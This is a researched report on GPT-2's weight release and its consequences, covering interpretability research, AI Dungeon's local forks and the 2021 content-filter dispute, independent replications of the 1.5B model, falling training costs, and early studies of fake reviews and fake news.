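Other researchers needed the weights to study how GPT-2 arrives at its predictions. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the model unfinished sentences about two people, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". In 100,000 such sentences, the 124M model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time.

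The team, mostly from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, looked for the parts of the model responsible. They concentrated on its 144 attention heads, which move information between token positions. To test a head, they ran the model on the original sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names. They then repeated the first run, replacing the head's output along a chosen route with its output from the second run. If the model's preference for "Mary" fell sharply, the head had been passing on information that the model needed.

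Working backwards from the prediction, Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that did most of the work. The main ones carry out three steps:

1. Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
2. S-Inhibition Heads use this information to turn the next group's attention away from "John". The S stands for the subject of the sentence.
3. Name Mover Heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

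The researchers checked the last step separately by calculating what a Name Mover Head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

When the researchers disabled the Name Mover Heads, other heads that normally did little took over their job. A test that disables one part at a time could therefore miss what that part does. A few heads pushed the model away from the correct answer, which may have kept it from being overconfident.

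The explanation is incomplete. It failed the hardest of the team's own tests, covers one narrow kind of sentence and leaves out the layers between the attention layers. The model could no longer do the task when the researchers disabled all but the first of these omitted layers. Still, Wang and colleagues believed theirs was the largest attempt so far to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from start to finish.

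Researchers were still using the same model and task in 2026. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) looked for signs in GPT-2's internal activity that it would get the name wrong. The paper used this task partly because its findings could be compared with the known circuit. It reported that GPT-2 was right 79.7% of the time, far less than the 99.3% given above. The two studies probably counted success differently, since "Mary" can be more likely than "John" while some other word, such as "the", is more likely than either.

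The circuit is now so well known that it can be a poor test for AI agents that do this kind of research, because an agent may repeat the published result instead of finding it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), a study of how to assess such agents, includes an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 described the main types of head in the GPT-2 circuit, evidently from its training data. The answer attributed the discovery to Anthropic, a rival AI company, though most of the team had worked at Redwood Research.

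### What hosted access would have kept

If OpenAI had offered GPT-2 only through its own servers, some of these projects could have gone ahead almost unchanged. Others needed more than a service that returns text:

| Project | Minimum access it needed |
|---|---|
| Talk to Transformer, Write With Transformer | Generated text |
| GPT-2 Explorer, the memorisation study | Generated text and token probabilities |
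| Gwern's poetry, the Reddit forum | Generated text and a way to fine-tune |
| Code completion that keeps code private | A copy on the user's own hardware |
| The name-picking study | The ability to read and change values inside the model |

OpenAI could have provided everything in the first three rows from its servers, but only if it chose to, and in 2019 it declined to supply even fine-tuning code. With local copies, King and disumbrationist did not have to persuade anyone that a toy or a forum of bots was worth supporting. Under hosted access, OpenAI could also have set prices, limited use and refused projects it disliked, and it could have used the same powers against spammers.

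Private code completion would have lost its main advantage, because customers would have had to send their code to OpenAI. The name-picking study would have been impossible through an ordinary text service. A company could let outsiders run such experiments on its servers, but it would have to give them access to the model's internal calculations and keep the same version available for years. The researchers who returned to the 124M model in 2026 could be sure it was the same one Wang and colleagues had studied.

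That model was also the one OpenAI considered safe enough to publish on the first day. Wang and colleagues did not need the 1.5B model, and Gwern got the smallest model to produce rhyme and metre within weeks of the announcement. For these uses, access to the weights mattered more than model size. Larger models mattered more for the memorisation study, whose method would also have worked through a hosted service that returned probabilities.

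## What happened when AI Dungeon 2 was copied to players' own computers?

AI Dungeon 2 was a text adventure in which GPT-2 wrote the story as the player went along. People played it both on a company's servers and on their own computers. In 2021 the company tried to stop players from producing one kind of text, and its efforts show how much an operator can enforce in each setting.

### A game that cost too much to download

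Nick Walton, a student at Brigham Young University in Utah, had the idea for AI Dungeon at a programming event in March 2019. In *Dungeons & Dragons*, a person called the dungeon master decides what happens when players try something unexpected, and Walton wanted a program to do this. His first version ran on the smallest GPT-2, and players chose from a menu of actions written by the model. *2019: A.I. Dungeon*, a history of the game, reprints one of the choices: "You attack me with a slice of bread; you don't get a chance." A few thousand people played this version.

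When OpenAI released the 1.5B model in November, Walton fine-tuned it on stories from ChooseYourStory, a website for branching text adventures. AI Dungeon's instructions describe how he turned each story into a series of transcripts. Each transcript set the scene, then alternated between a player's action, on a line starting with ">", and its result. A model trained on such text learns to follow an action with a consequence, so Walton could drop the menu and let players type whatever they liked. The training ran on eight GPUs with 32 GB of memory each, far more than a hobbyist would own.

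Walton had not asked the writers. Some of them were upset to find their stories in a public GitHub account, and later noticed their characters' names in the game.

AI Dungeon's release post (2019) is dated 5 December, a month after OpenAI published the full weights. The game was a Colab notebook, so players needed only a browser and a Google account. But every new session copied the model, about 5 GB by Walton's count, from the project's storage to one of Google's machines. Google lent the machine for free but charged 30 to 40 cents for each transfer, which a BYU research laboratory paid.

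Harris (2020), in *Creating the ever-improvising text adventures of AI Dungeon 2*, quotes Walton as saying that the charges passed $20,000 within a few days. Walton later recalled that everyone agreed to do something when the bill reached $20,000, and that it rose to $50,000 in three days. The $20,000 figure may therefore be a partial count. At 30 to 40 cents each, $50,000 would pay for 125,000 to 167,000 downloads. That is plausible for a game with 100,000 players in its first week, since many would have started it more than once.

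### Torrents and installers

Walton took the model offline. For a while, the *AIDungeon2* project page carried a notice that it was "temporarily unavailable to download due to cost". Within 12 hours, players found a way to share the file over BitTorrent, a system in which everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others. The players' own internet connections now carried the traffic, so nobody had to pay Google for it. Walton also no longer controlled the supply, since others could get the file as long as some players kept sharing it.

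BitTorrent worked badly with Colab because each session started on an empty machine that had to download the whole file again. On a home computer, a player had to download it only once. The blogger familiarcycle (2019) gave the slow downloads as the reason for moving the game to a PC. The blogger's guide, *How to run AI Dungeon 2 on your Windows box*, appeared on 9 December, four days after the game's release.

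Installing the game took eight steps, and several could easily go wrong. The game did not work with the newest version of Python. To use a graphics card, players needed a specific version of Nvidia's software and had to join the company's developer programme to get another component. The blogger Familiarcycle had a GTX 970 graphics card that ran out of memory, so they played on the computer's main processor, which was slower.

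Six weeks later familiarcycle released a free installer that did most of this automatically. In *Coldcut* (2020), the post announcing it, the blogger wrote that many people played through Walton's new web and mobile apps and many others through Colab. Both were faster than most home computers. Familiarcycle preferred playing locally because it allowed a choice of forks, some of which had features the official game lacked, such as letting players write their own opening situation. Another spin-off, Storybro, could download the model by torrent itself.

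Walton and his brother Alan had meanwhile founded a company, Latitude, to run the game. Its servers kept the model and sent players only text, which took a few hundred bytes per turn instead of 5 GB of weights per session. Latitude sold subscriptions to cover the cost of computing. By February 2020 the game had more than a million players. There is no comparable count for the local versions because nobody had to register to use them.

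### From the Clover Edition to KoboldAI

The Clover Edition, the fork that could run the model in half precision, came out of discussions on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Its developers rewrote the interface, added a large collection of fan-written opening scenes, and made some player actions fail to make the game harder. They also tried to stop the model from repeating itself, a common complaint about the original. One player had typed "stop repeating myself" and received the sentence "You stop repeating yourself" a dozen times.

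*AID2: Clover Edition*, the project's instructions, offered official support only for local installation, though it acknowledged that most people had been playing on Colab from the beginning. Their game was free and independent of Latitude, but it still ran on Google's machines.

The developers distributed the weights by torrent and wanted to put every model players cared about into a single torrent. The instructions include a call for volunteers, because the developer's own connection would have taken days to download the models and longer to share them. They direct questions to the project's GitHub page "Unless MicroAndSoft deletes us", a joke about Microsoft, which owns GitHub. If Microsoft had deleted the page, players would have lost a convenient place to get the code and report faults, but the torrents would have kept working.

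Later versions also supported GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion parameters from EleutherAI, a group that publishes its models' weights. *AIDungeon2 Clover Edition* lists five downloads, including a collection of four 774M models and two versions of GPT-Neo whose names indicate sexual content. GPT-Neo took about six minutes per reply on an ordinary processor, several times as long as the 1.5B GPT-2.

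A developer called VE FORBRYDERNE, who kept a copy of the Clover Edition, became a main contributor to KoboldAI, according to SourcePulse's *KoboldAI-Client by KoboldAI*. KoboldAI is a program for writing stories with a language model through a web browser. It took its way of entering actions from Unleashed, another AI Dungeon 2 fork. Players could also switch to a novel-writing mode or use it as a chatbot.

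The oldest file date in an early copy of KoboldAI (2021) is 2 May 2021, six days after Latitude began testing a new content filter. The filter may have sped up the release, but the program already had its main features by then, so some of the work was probably done before the filter test. KoboldAI could import stories from AI Dungeon. A separate tool downloaded everything in a player's account, and the player could then pick a story and continue it with a different model.

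KoboldAI's later instructions list a 6-billion-parameter model by VE FORBRYDERNE that imitates AI Dungeon. By then, GPT-2 had dropped out of the main lists, and most of the models that fans fine-tuned came from EleutherAI and Facebook. In one list of eleven models, three are labeled NSFW ("not safe for work"), which the instructions define as unsuitable for children, workplaces and livestreams.

Players with weak computers could borrow someone else's. dbzer0's *The KoboldAI Horde* describes a network in which volunteers lend their graphics cards to strangers. The developer warned that volunteers could read the text they received, though they wouldn't know who had sent it. Only players who ran the model on their own computers could be sure that nobody else saw their stories.

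### The filters of spring 2021

In mid-2020 Latitude began using GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. OpenAI did not publish the model's weights, so Latitude had to send players' text to OpenAI's servers. This allowed OpenAI to monitor the game's output.

In April 2021 OpenAI told Latitude that some players were getting the game to write sexual stories involving children. According to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), OpenAI said a new monitoring system had revealed this. AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, a later apology to players, instead states that Latitude learned of such stories early in the year, because players were publishing them, and itself raised the matter with OpenAI.

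The two companies agreed that the game should not produce this material, but Latitude objected to the deadline. It could either quickly build its own filter or adopt OpenAI's, which also blocked subjects such as sex between adults and fantasy violence. Latitude believed that if it did neither, OpenAI might shut the game down.

Latitude switched on its own filter on 26 April without telling players, and explained it in a blog post the next day. Players reported that the filter wrongly flagged an "8-year-old laptop". Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* quotes a player whose character was a mother and could no longer hug her children goodbye. Other players posted examples of text that the filter should have caught but didn't.

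Latitude's staff also read private stories that the filter had flagged. If a flag looked correct, they might then read the player's other stories. Two players told Vice that they used explicit scenarios in the game as a kind of therapy, one of them to deal with childhood sexual abuse. Many players accepted that Latitude had to act on the banned content but had never expected a person to read what they wrote.

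The program also banned some players automatically, sometimes wrongly. Players then discovered that Latitude's fine-tuning text contained unsafe material. Latitude removed it and trained a new model, but found that OpenAI's underlying model had also been trained on such material. Some players had therefore lost their accounts over passages the model had introduced.

The game's rating in Google's app store fell from a high of 4.8 to 2.6, according to Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*. More than 6,000 people joined the chat server of NovelAI, a planned competitor based on GPT-Neo, within days. NovelAI would also be a hosted service with its own rules, but it would not need OpenAI's permission to operate.

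Latitude stopped reading private stories in August 2021. It later changed its main AI supplier and encrypted players' stories. It kept a filter, which it says rarely causes trouble now.

### What Latitude and OpenAI could enforce

The same measures would have had little effect on a copy of the 2019 game:

| Measure | Hosted game in 2021 | Copy on a player's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding banned text | OpenAI's monitoring and Latitude's filter checked stories | Neither company received the stories |
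| Blocking it | The filter stopped the reply | The player could delete any filter from the code |
| Punishing the player | Latitude banned accounts, some of them by mistake | The game needed no account |
| Correcting the model | Latitude removed unsafe text and trained again | The old weights kept working |
| Ending access | OpenAI could cut off Latitude | Other players could supply the file |

Wired reported that players noticed the game writing children into sexual scenes in its first months, when it ran on GPT-2 and not yet on GPT-3. Walton acknowledged within days of the launch that players had sent him disturbing examples. OpenAI had no part in running the game at that time and had already released the model publicly. It could make demands in 2021 because it could see the game's text and withdraw its service.

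Latitude could not correct the copies either. It has not said when the unsafe text entered its training data. If Walton's first collection of stories already contained it, the 2019 weights were trained on it too. Those weights are still in circulation, and the copy in lukasstraub2's *AI Dungeon 2 model*, which comes from the official torrent, was downloaded 323 times in one month in the summer of 2026.

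OpenAI's control over the hosted game depended partly on GPT-3 being much better than anything players could run themselves. One long-time player told Wired that the improvement in storytelling over the earlier model was "heavenly". Many players were angry in spring 2021, but leaving Latitude for a local copy meant going back to GPT-2 or waiting minutes for GPT-Neo to respond. Local options improved over the next few years, and KoboldAI's later lists include a model with 20 billion parameters.

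Local copies also protected players who had done nothing wrong. They couldn't lose an account by mistake, no employee could read their stories, and no outsider could take the stories from a company's database, as happened to AI Dungeon the same month. Latitude confirms in *2021 API Vulnerability* that someone exploited a flaw to access its systems between 15 and 19 April. Sellers of local games noticed the demand for privacy. The Epic Games Store page for *AIdventure*, which can run all four sizes of GPT-2, promises "No moderator reading your stories".

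### Was Woolf right about erotica?

In September 2019, before the 1.5B model was available, Woolf predicted that GPT-2 would produce more erotica than fake news. The prediction comes at the end of *How To Make Custom AI-Generated Text With GPT-2*, Woolf's introduction to gpt-2-simple.

Players began using AI Dungeon 2 for sexual stories almost at once. In a comment under the release post, one player marvelled at how long a pornographic story had stayed coherent. The game's official forums soon had separate channels for adult content. Latitude added an optional "safe mode" that screened out certain words, and some players found that it improved the erotic writing because the model used euphemisms instead.

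The only large count of sexual content comes from the person who got into Latitude's systems. They downloaded several hundred thousand stories from four days in April 2021, searched 188,000 of them for sexually explicit words, and found such words in 31%, or about 58,000. They also estimated that about half of all stories were marked NSFW. The sample predates the filter, which therefore cannot have reduced the share.

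This count is weaker evidence for Woolf than it looks. By 2021 the game ran on GPT-3, and players of the local GPT-2 versions left no database to search. A word search also doesn't show what a story is about, and some players got sexual content they never asked for. Wired describes people who tried to mount a dragon and got an unwelcome sexual scene, and the Utah Business reporter's first game without safe mode began as a princess's quest and turned graphic.

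Woolf's comparison also requires a count of fake news, and people who write it with a local model have no reason to report it. The evidence indicates that erotica became a major use of GPT-2-based games within weeks, but it can't establish the ratio of erotica to fake news.

A ratio would not settle how dangerous GPT-2 was either. Most players wrote stories for themselves and published nothing, while a single false news story can reach thousands of people. In February 2019, OpenAI was worried about text meant to deceive or harass others. The four malicious uses it named did not include sexual stories about children, the content that led it to intervene two years later.

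## How hard was it to copy the model OpenAI withheld?

Woolf, Walton and disumbrationist all built on weights that OpenAI had published. OpenAI didn't release the 1.5B weights until November 2019, so before then anyone who wanted a model of that size had to train their own from random parameters and hope it would be as good as OpenAI's.

The paper by Radford and colleagues gave a good programmer enough information to collect similar web pages and write the missing training code. Computing power was a bigger obstacle, because the hardware for OpenAI's week-long run rented for about $6,000 a day. The paper also left out many small decisions, such as how OpenAI cleaned the web pages and how it changed the learning rate during training. Mistakes in these are hard to notice, because a program with poor settings still runs and produces a model of the right size, but a worse one.

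### A student in Munich

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had trained a 1.5B model. He had taught himself machine learning and had never used a TPU or a transformer, the type of neural network used in GPT-2. In his technical post, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimated that the project took 200 hours, mostly in April and May. He spent €600 to €800 on cloud services to collect the text, test the code and run experiments.

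Google gave Leahy the expensive part, computing power, for free through a programme that lends TPUs to researchers. Whenever he ran short, he told the programme's staff, and to his surprise they usually gave him what he asked for without a formal application. He ended up with a "pod" of 512 TPU cores for about a week. At Google's usual price of $8 an hour for eight cores, that would have cost about $86,000. Its market value was somewhat lower because Google could interrupt Leahy's run at any time and charged less for machines on those terms. Leahy believed the pod was more powerful than the machine OpenAI had used.

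Leahy spent much of his own time on software problems. According to Google's documentation, a program could connect several TPUs by listing their names, but his program worked on one TPU and crashed on two. After hours of looking for his mistake, he read Google's code and found that nobody had written that feature.

Where the paper gave no details, Leahy had to guess. He didn't know OpenAI's schedule for the learning rate, or how it had used dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. He assumed that OpenAI had joined its documents into one long text with a marker between them. Adam, the optimiser he thought OpenAI had used, needed too much memory for his TPUs even with 16-bit numbers, so he chose Adafactor, which needs less. He also made a change of his own, which he called "artistic freedom": 70% of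 the time, the program trained only on documents of at least 512 tokens.

Leahy had already published his training code, instructions for collecting the data, and two smaller models. One of these was slightly larger than OpenAI's 355M model, which made it the largest GPT-2 model the public could download at the time. He promised to release the 1.5B model on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to. In a long essay he argued, among other things, that access to such a model could help people learn to cope with misinformation online.

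### Why Leahy withheld his model

OpenAI contacted Leahy almost immediately. He spent an hour talking to Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu, who described possible dangers of the model and much more internal debate than OpenAI's posts had suggested. He appreciated the conversation but still planned to release his model. Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, and less than a week after his first essay he announced that he would not release the model.

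Leahy still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2, but his new argument was about later models. He expected that someone would eventually create "something truly dangerous", and thought researchers needed to agree on safety norms before then. Careers and market share often depend on publishing first, so a laboratory that delays a release to check for harm may lose out to one that doesn't. Leahy wanted researchers to be able to delay without ridicule or penalty, even if their fears later proved wrong. Overriding OpenAI's decision would have made such delays less worthwhile.

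This argument doesn't depend on the quality of his model, which was poor. He had never evaluated it properly. In an *Addendum* to the announcement, he admitted that he had let test data mix with training data and had used measures whose mathematics he didn't understand. The samples he showed came from a version about halfway through training. He had assumed the result would be similar to OpenAI's because his hardware was at least equal to theirs and his code followed the paper closely.

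With OpenAI's help, he compared the two models by their perplexity, which is usually used to test how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Carlini and colleagues later used it to find memorised text. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Dividing 1 by the perplexity gives the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model assigned to the correct token.

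| Test | OpenAI's 1.5B | Leahy's 1.5B | OpenAI's 124M |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 | 29.41 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 8.63 | 109.47 | 35.13 |
| PTB (newspaper text) | 36.51 | 202.29 | 65.85 |

The first two columns of figures are Leahy's. The last comes from Radford and colleagues, who scored the tests slightly differently, but the gaps are far too large for that to matter. On LAMBADA, OpenAI's large model gave the right word a typical probability of about one in nine, compared with one in 109 for Leahy's. His model also did worse on every test than the smallest GPT-2, which was already public, and he doubted that his was as dangerous.

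Leahy still refused to release his model. He believed that he had found the faults in his setup and that they were easy to fix, so someone could save a good deal of computing by starting from his weights. Releasing the model would also have undermined his message. Some readers called the decision symbolic, and Leahy agreed. He already knew the model was weak when he announced that he would withhold it, so his restraint is weak evidence of what he would have done with a working copy. His training code stayed public, and anyone with a similar pod could have run it with better settings.

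### OpenGPT-2

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, did release their copy in August 2019, just after OpenAI released the 774M model and more than two months before it released the 1.5B model. Like Leahy, they had no experience with language models and got their computing power from Google's programme, but unlike him they had two professors as co-authors and code that already worked.

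Gokaslan and Cohen adapted their program from Grover, a GPT-2-style model that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built to write and detect fake news. They changed Grover's training objective to match GPT-2's but kept most of its settings, which Grover's developers had already tested on a similarly large collection of text. That testing probably helped the students avoid the kind of mistakes that ruined Leahy's model.

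They still needed a substitute for WebText, and built one called OpenWebText. They started from a public archive of Reddit posts and a web-scraping program that another developer had written, then processed the pages in several steps:

1. They collected links with more than three upvotes and dropped those to videos, PDFs and other files unlikely to contain usable text.
2. They removed Wikipedia, because several standard tests use it, and extracted the text from the remaining pages.
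3. They kept only the pages that a language-identification program classed as English.
4. To find near-copies, they broke each document into overlapping runs of five words or tokens and compared the sets. If two documents had a similarity above 0.5, they removed the duplicate.
5. They discarded documents of fewer than 128 tokens, which tended to be less coherent.

When OpenAI later published 260,000 documents from WebText, the students could see where they had guessed wrong. OpenAI's documents ranged from 40 to 1,024 tokens. OpenWebText had no maximum length and a higher minimum, though the students had counted tokens differently. They had tried several times, without success, to reach Radford and colleagues with questions about the model and its evaluation.

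*OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reports that the copy reached perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. The copy also had some of the same weaknesses. For example, when it was given the opening of a rant against recycling, the text it generated at first accused recyclers of shuffling the problem around, but ended by urging readers to separate their plastics and join "the world's largest recycling network".

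The students gave two arguments for releasing the model. First, they argued that OpenAI's delay could only work if GPT-2 was difficult to copy, and since two beginners had managed it, an "overwhelming number" of others could too. Second, they argued that large language models were the best available tools for recognising machine-written text, so people who wanted to counter misuse needed access to one.

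The first argument is right about the skill required but understates the expense. Gokaslan and colleagues estimated that their training run would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. They noted that slower machines would be cheaper, but few hobbyists could have paid even a fraction of that amount, though a government or medium-sized company could easily have paid it. For everyone else, access to a 1.5B model in the summer of 2019 depended largely on whether Google, an OpenAI competitor, would lend them the machines. Google had supplied both student projects, though the Brown team stressed that this did not mean Google endorsed their views.

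OpenWebText stayed in use longer than the model. Facebook used it to train RoBERTa, a widely used language model for analysing text. By early 2023 it was the most downloaded of 20,000 datasets on Hugging Face, with about 1.2 million downloads in February alone, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023). Gokaslan said this was because researchers needed a substitute for the data and training code OpenAI had withheld.

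### Other groups that could have released a copy

In August 2019 OpenAI said it had spoken to "more than five groups" that had replicated GPT-2, but it didn't name them or explain how closely their models matched its own. It described such conversations as difficult because they involved other organisations' unreleased systems and it was often unclear whom to approach.

Several organisations had talked openly about their work. Hugging Face and Grover's developers held back their larger models, as OpenAI had. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, on the grounds that the public versions of Grover and GPT-2 were just as large. The chip maker Nvidia trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the one OpenAI was withholding.

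When OpenAI wrote its August post, nobody had published a model as large as the full GPT-2. A fair number of well-funded laboratories could train one by then, but they had mostly been willing to wait. Gokaslan and Cohen published one within days of the post.

### From $43,000 to $40

Replication has since become cheap enough for a hobby. Karpathy worked out the $43,000 estimate for OpenAI's original run in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (2026):

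32 TPUs × 168 hours × $8 per hour = $43,008

His sources were a 2019 Reddit thread and a description of the model on Hugging Face. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a teaching text, credits the number to Radford and colleagues, but their paper gives no cost. The estimate is plausible, since the Brown students independently arrived at $50,000 for a similar run. It covers one successful run and excludes the experiments OpenAI did beforehand.

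In May 2024, Karpathy trained a 124M model, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 10 billion tokens of FineWeb, a public collection of web text. It took 90 minutes on eight rented GPUs and cost $20, according to Willison's *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (2024). In July he trained the full 1.5B design for $672, according to Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024), though he cautioned that his evaluations were not comprehensive.

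Karpathy then stopped trying to rebuild GPT-2 and looked for the fastest way to train any model that beat its score on CORE, which combines 22 tests into one number. He did this with nanochat, a compact program for training a small chatbot from start to finish. On CORE, random guessing scores 0, a perfect model scores 1, and GPT-2 scores 0.2565.

At first this took about 12 hours on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips, which Willison (2025) priced at around $24 an hour in *nanochat*. The later times come from the project's own records.

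| Date | What the run had to match | Training time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | (OpenAI's original run) | 168 hours | about $43,000 |
| July 2024 | GPT-2's size and design | 24 hours | $672 |
| October 2025 | GPT-2's CORE score | about 12 hours | about $290 |
| January 2026 | GPT-2's CORE score | 3.04 hours | $73 |
| 4 March 2026 | GPT-2's CORE score | 2.02 hours | $48 |
| 14 March 2026 | GPT-2's CORE score | 1.65 hours | about $40 |

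The last row is the newest result for a model at the level of the large GPT-2, and it was still the latest entry in June, according to RepoPilot's *karpathy/nanochat* (2026). At $24 an hour, it costs about a thousandth of what it did in 2019. *Agentic Large Language Models*, from October, still gives the older figure of $48. A two-hour run costs about $15 on spare capacity that the provider can take back at any moment, according to the project's own guide, *nanochat*.

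Willison quotes Karpathy's calculation in January that the cost had fallen about 2.5-fold a year, but the decline sped up over time. From 2019 to July 2024, while the target was still GPT-2's own design, the cost fell a little more than twofold a year. It then fell 17-fold in 20 months, partly because Karpathy no longer had to keep that design and could replace any part that slowed training. The July 2024 program was also not yet well tuned.

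*Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* attributes the overall fall in cost to better chips, software, training methods and data. In March 2026, for example, Karpathy switched the training data to ClimbMix, another public collection of web text, and training time dropped from 2.76 hours to 2.02. He had tried several other collections, and each had made the results worse. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, AI agents working on their own found the next set of improvements by experimenting on a smaller, 12-layer model. The changes also worked on the 24-layer model and cut training time to 1.80 hours.

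These times leave out evaluation, and the costs leave out failed experiments, which someone repeating the run doesn't have to pay for. Leahy spent 200 hours finding text, writing code and guessing at settings, but a beginner in 2026 can download the text, code and settings and start the run with one script.

Training doesn't require a rented server either. *nanochat-d24* (2026) adapts the program to train a model with 1.38 billion parameters on a single RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes a model that one person wrote in the evenings and trained in 43 hours, on a budget that would have bought about four hours of OpenAI's 2019 training run. The model has more than twice as many parameters as the largest GPT-2, and its CORE score is about 50% higher.

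### Matching the score without matching the model

None of these runs from 2025 and 2026 recreates GPT-2. The January model has 24 layers instead of GPT-2's 48, has a context window twice as long, encodes word order differently and was trained on web pages selected for their educational value. Its parameters are unrelated to OpenAI's. Leahy's model, by contrast, had GPT-2's dimensions but performed far worse.

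The 2.02-hour recipe did not match GPT-2's score every time. Karpathy ran it seven times with identical settings, and small random differences in training gave CORE scores from 0.251 to 0.268. The average was just above GPT-2's 0.2565, but three models fell below it. nanochat therefore also tracks how well each model predicts unseen text, which varies less from run to run. The next recipe beat GPT-2's score by a wider margin, averaging 0.269 over five runs.

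CORE also measures only certain abilities. Many of its questions are exam-style, which favours a model trained on educational pages. That advantage may not carry over to news stories, verse or abusive posts, which WebText could have included through its Reddit links. Someone who wants a cheap source of passable English would probably not care about the difference. But it would have mattered to Wang and colleagues, because the 26 attention heads they traced belong to one set of weights, and to Carlini and colleagues, who were looking for what OpenAI's model had memorised.

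Matching GPT-2's score is furthest from copying the model in the NanoGPT Speedrun, where contestants try to reach the small GPT-2's prediction accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100s. They must get the average loss on a set of web pages down to 3.28, a perplexity of about 27. Since May 2024, they have cut the time from 45 minutes to 39.9 seconds in nearly 100 successive improvements. In October 2026, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reported a time of 6.7 seconds, which costs less than five cents at $24 an hour.

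Brunborg reached this result by giving the model a lookup table. While the GPUs trained, the machine's CPUs, which had been mostly idle, scanned 37 billion tokens of text and recorded which tokens tended to follow each short sequence. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. This works because web text is often repeated. For example, the test pages include passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice* that also appear a few times in the table's source text. On passages like these, a model without hints had a perplexity between 30 and 100, while the model with hints had a perplexity between 1.03 and 1.21, which is close to certainty.

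Most of the gain came from more ordinary text, such as birthday wishes and advertisements. But the contest uses only the average score, so a model can match GPT-2's score by being nearly perfect on phrases it can look up and worse on everything else.

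## What misuse did tests demonstrate, and what misuse was found?

In 2019, while Leahy and the Brown students argued over the largest GPT-2, other researchers tested what harm the model could do. They used it to write fake product reviews, news stories, extremist propaganda and comments to a US government agency, and published their work. Their experiments show what GPT-2 could do for someone who wanted to deceive people, but there is much less evidence on whether anyone actually used it that way.

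### Fake reviews from the smallest model

A seller who wants better ratings can pay people to write reviews, but each review adds to the cost. In *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019) tested whether someone with little skill could produce fake reviews in bulk with free software. They retrained the 124M model using Shepperd's fork. They trained one copy on 3.6 million Amazon reviews, which took two weeks on a machine with a server GPU, and another on 560,000 Yelp reviews, which took five days.

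The researchers used 1,000 real reviews each from Amazon and Yelp as prompts and generated 20 new reviews from each one. A second language model then classified the results as positive or negative, so that an attacker could discard those with the wrong sentiment. The fine-tuned GPT-2 kept the original sentiment 67.0% of the time on Amazon and 67.7% on Yelp, so about a third had to be discarded. Random sentiment would have matched about half the time. The fake reviews also strayed from the original subject. For example, a complaint about a shirt with a hole in it led to one about a rude manager.

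Eighty volunteers, about half of them native English speakers, then tried to pick the real review from sets of one real and three fake reviews. For comparison, the researchers generated fakes with an mLSTM, an older kind of neural network, and with a version of it that an expert could set to write positive or negative reviews. The table gives the share of correct picks, which would be 25% with random guessing.

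| Program that wrote the fakes | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M, not fine-tuned | 29.1% | 20.8% |
| GPT-2 124M, fine-tuned | 25.9% | 28.3% |
| mLSTM | 25.4% | 34.6% |
| mLSTM with the sentiment set | 29.1% | 26.7% |

The study collected 1,025 of these picks. If they were spread evenly over the eight figures, each figure is based on about 128 picks and could be off by 7 or 8 points by chance. Only the 34.6% is clearly better than guessing. The volunteers also rated the reviews' fluency from 1 to 5. They gave the fine-tuned GPT-2's Amazon reviews 3.23 and the real ones 2.95, but on Yelp they rated the real reviews slightly higher.

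The older network's fake Amazon reviews fooled people just as well, so the result is weaker evidence against GPT-2 in particular. Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the harm a release adds to what was already possible. GPT-2 seems to have mainly made fakes easier to produce. According to Adelani and colleagues, earlier methods needed an expert to train the network and correct its output to fit the product, while theirs combined models and code that anyone could download.

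The volunteers read only the first three sentences of each review, and a text that short is less likely to contradict itself than a longer one. Nobody posted the fakes, so the study didn't test the defences of Amazon or Yelp, which can also check who is posting and how often.

### Fake news stories from the larger models

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, OpenAI's partners at Cornell, tested whether readers would believe news stories written by GPT-2. They had three sizes of the model continue a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. For the first surveys, a person chose the few most readable of about 20 attempts. Solaiman and colleagues report that readers found the 355M model's chosen stories credible about 66% of the time. The figure for the two larger models was around 75%, statistically similar to that for the real article. In August 2019, OpenAI had reported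 a wider gap, with 72% of one group of readers finding GPT-2's articles credible and 83% finding the newspaper's credible.

A small propaganda team could realistically pick out the model's best attempts, but those don't show what it usually writes, so Kreps and McCain ran a second study without a human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model, and a program removed advertisements and other stray text. For each model, 200 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4.

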